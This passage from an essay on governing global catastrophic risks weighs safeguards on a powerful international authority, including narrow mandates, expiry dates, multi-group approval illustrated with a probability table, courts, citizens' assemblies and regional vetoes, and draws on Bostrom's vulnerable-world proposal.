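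Poorer states have a more specific fear that powerful states will write the rules and then exempt themselves, as the recognised nuclear powers did in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also have reason to worry about the point in Bostrom's paper that, in theory, one superpower strong enough to impose its will on everyone would be enough to prevent devastation.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* warns that a gap in one country's rules could put the whole world at risk. Inspectors who acted on this warning would spend much of their time in countries with the fewest regulators, although the most powerful AI systems are mainly in the United States and China. Poorer states would probably trust a global body more if they held half the seats on its governing committee, as they do at the ozone fund, and if it inspected the largest developers first.

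Other critics prefer local and networked action, partly because separate bodies are less likely to fail all at once. Bostrom partly agrees, warning that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Separate action suits food reserves, hospitals and most disaster planning. It helps much less with problems such as laboratory safety, where one careless member can endanger everyone, because a network cannot make that member comply.

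### Safeguards and what they cost

A **narrow mandate** is the simplest protection. Bostrom's proposal would require a global authority only for disputes that could devastate civilisation, and preventive policing only for acts that nearly everyone condemns. However, a narrow body cannot act on a new hazard until governments amend its mandate, so it loses much of the benefit of covering every risk. A mandate also restricts officials without limiting what their equipment can do, so a camera installed to spot bomb-making still records everything else in view.

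**Expiry dates** force a vote on whether a body keeps its powers, but they do not guarantee that the vote is careful. Congress put them on several of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, then renewed those powers repeatedly before they lapsed in 2020. An expiry date can also end useful work, as it may for the nuclear war panel after 2027, and a laboratory that wanted to avoid inspectors could wait for a gap between mandates.

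Splitting a global body's powers would require several independent groups to agree before it acted. Bostrom suggests designing surveillance so that it works only with permission from more than one group. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that a committee whose members come from different institutions is less likely to take reckless risks, but warns that the institutions may come to depend on one another or start thinking alike.

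To illustrate the drawback with invented numbers, suppose each of five groups would approve a justified emergency action 90% of the time and an abusive one 20% of the time.

| Rule | Justified actions approved | Abusive actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group can act | Almost 100% | 67% |
| Three of the five must agree | 99% | 6% |
| All five must agree | 59% | 0.03% |

Three out of five looks like a good compromise, but only if the groups are independent. If the same few governments appointed all five, the protection would mostly disappear.

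**Courts** could overturn abuses and compensate the victims. But they are slow, and Bostrom's worst case allows only hours or days to act. They would also struggle with secret evidence and, as Wilson saw, with unprecedented disasters. A body could act first and have a court review its decision within, say, 30 days. The court could then allow a closed laboratory to reopen, but it could not undo a bombing. An international court would still need governments to enforce its rulings.

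**Citizens' assemblies**, whose members are chosen by lot, could decide in advance which powers a global body may use and when. They would be too slow to help during an emergency. France's 150-member assembly on climate policy took about nine months, and the government did not adopt all of its proposals. Governments would be reluctant to show military secrets to the members, who might have to rely on what they are told about some dangers.

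**Regional vetoes** would most directly address poorer states' fear of domination. If a majority in any of the UN's five regional groups could block a decision, 28 African governments could protect the continent from rules they considered unfair. But 12 of the 23 governments in the Eastern European group could also block a decision that the other 181 UN members wanted. The vetoes would do less damage if they applied only to new powers and not to inspections under existing rules. The chemical weapons treaty's rule on challenge inspections already protects such inspections in a similar way.
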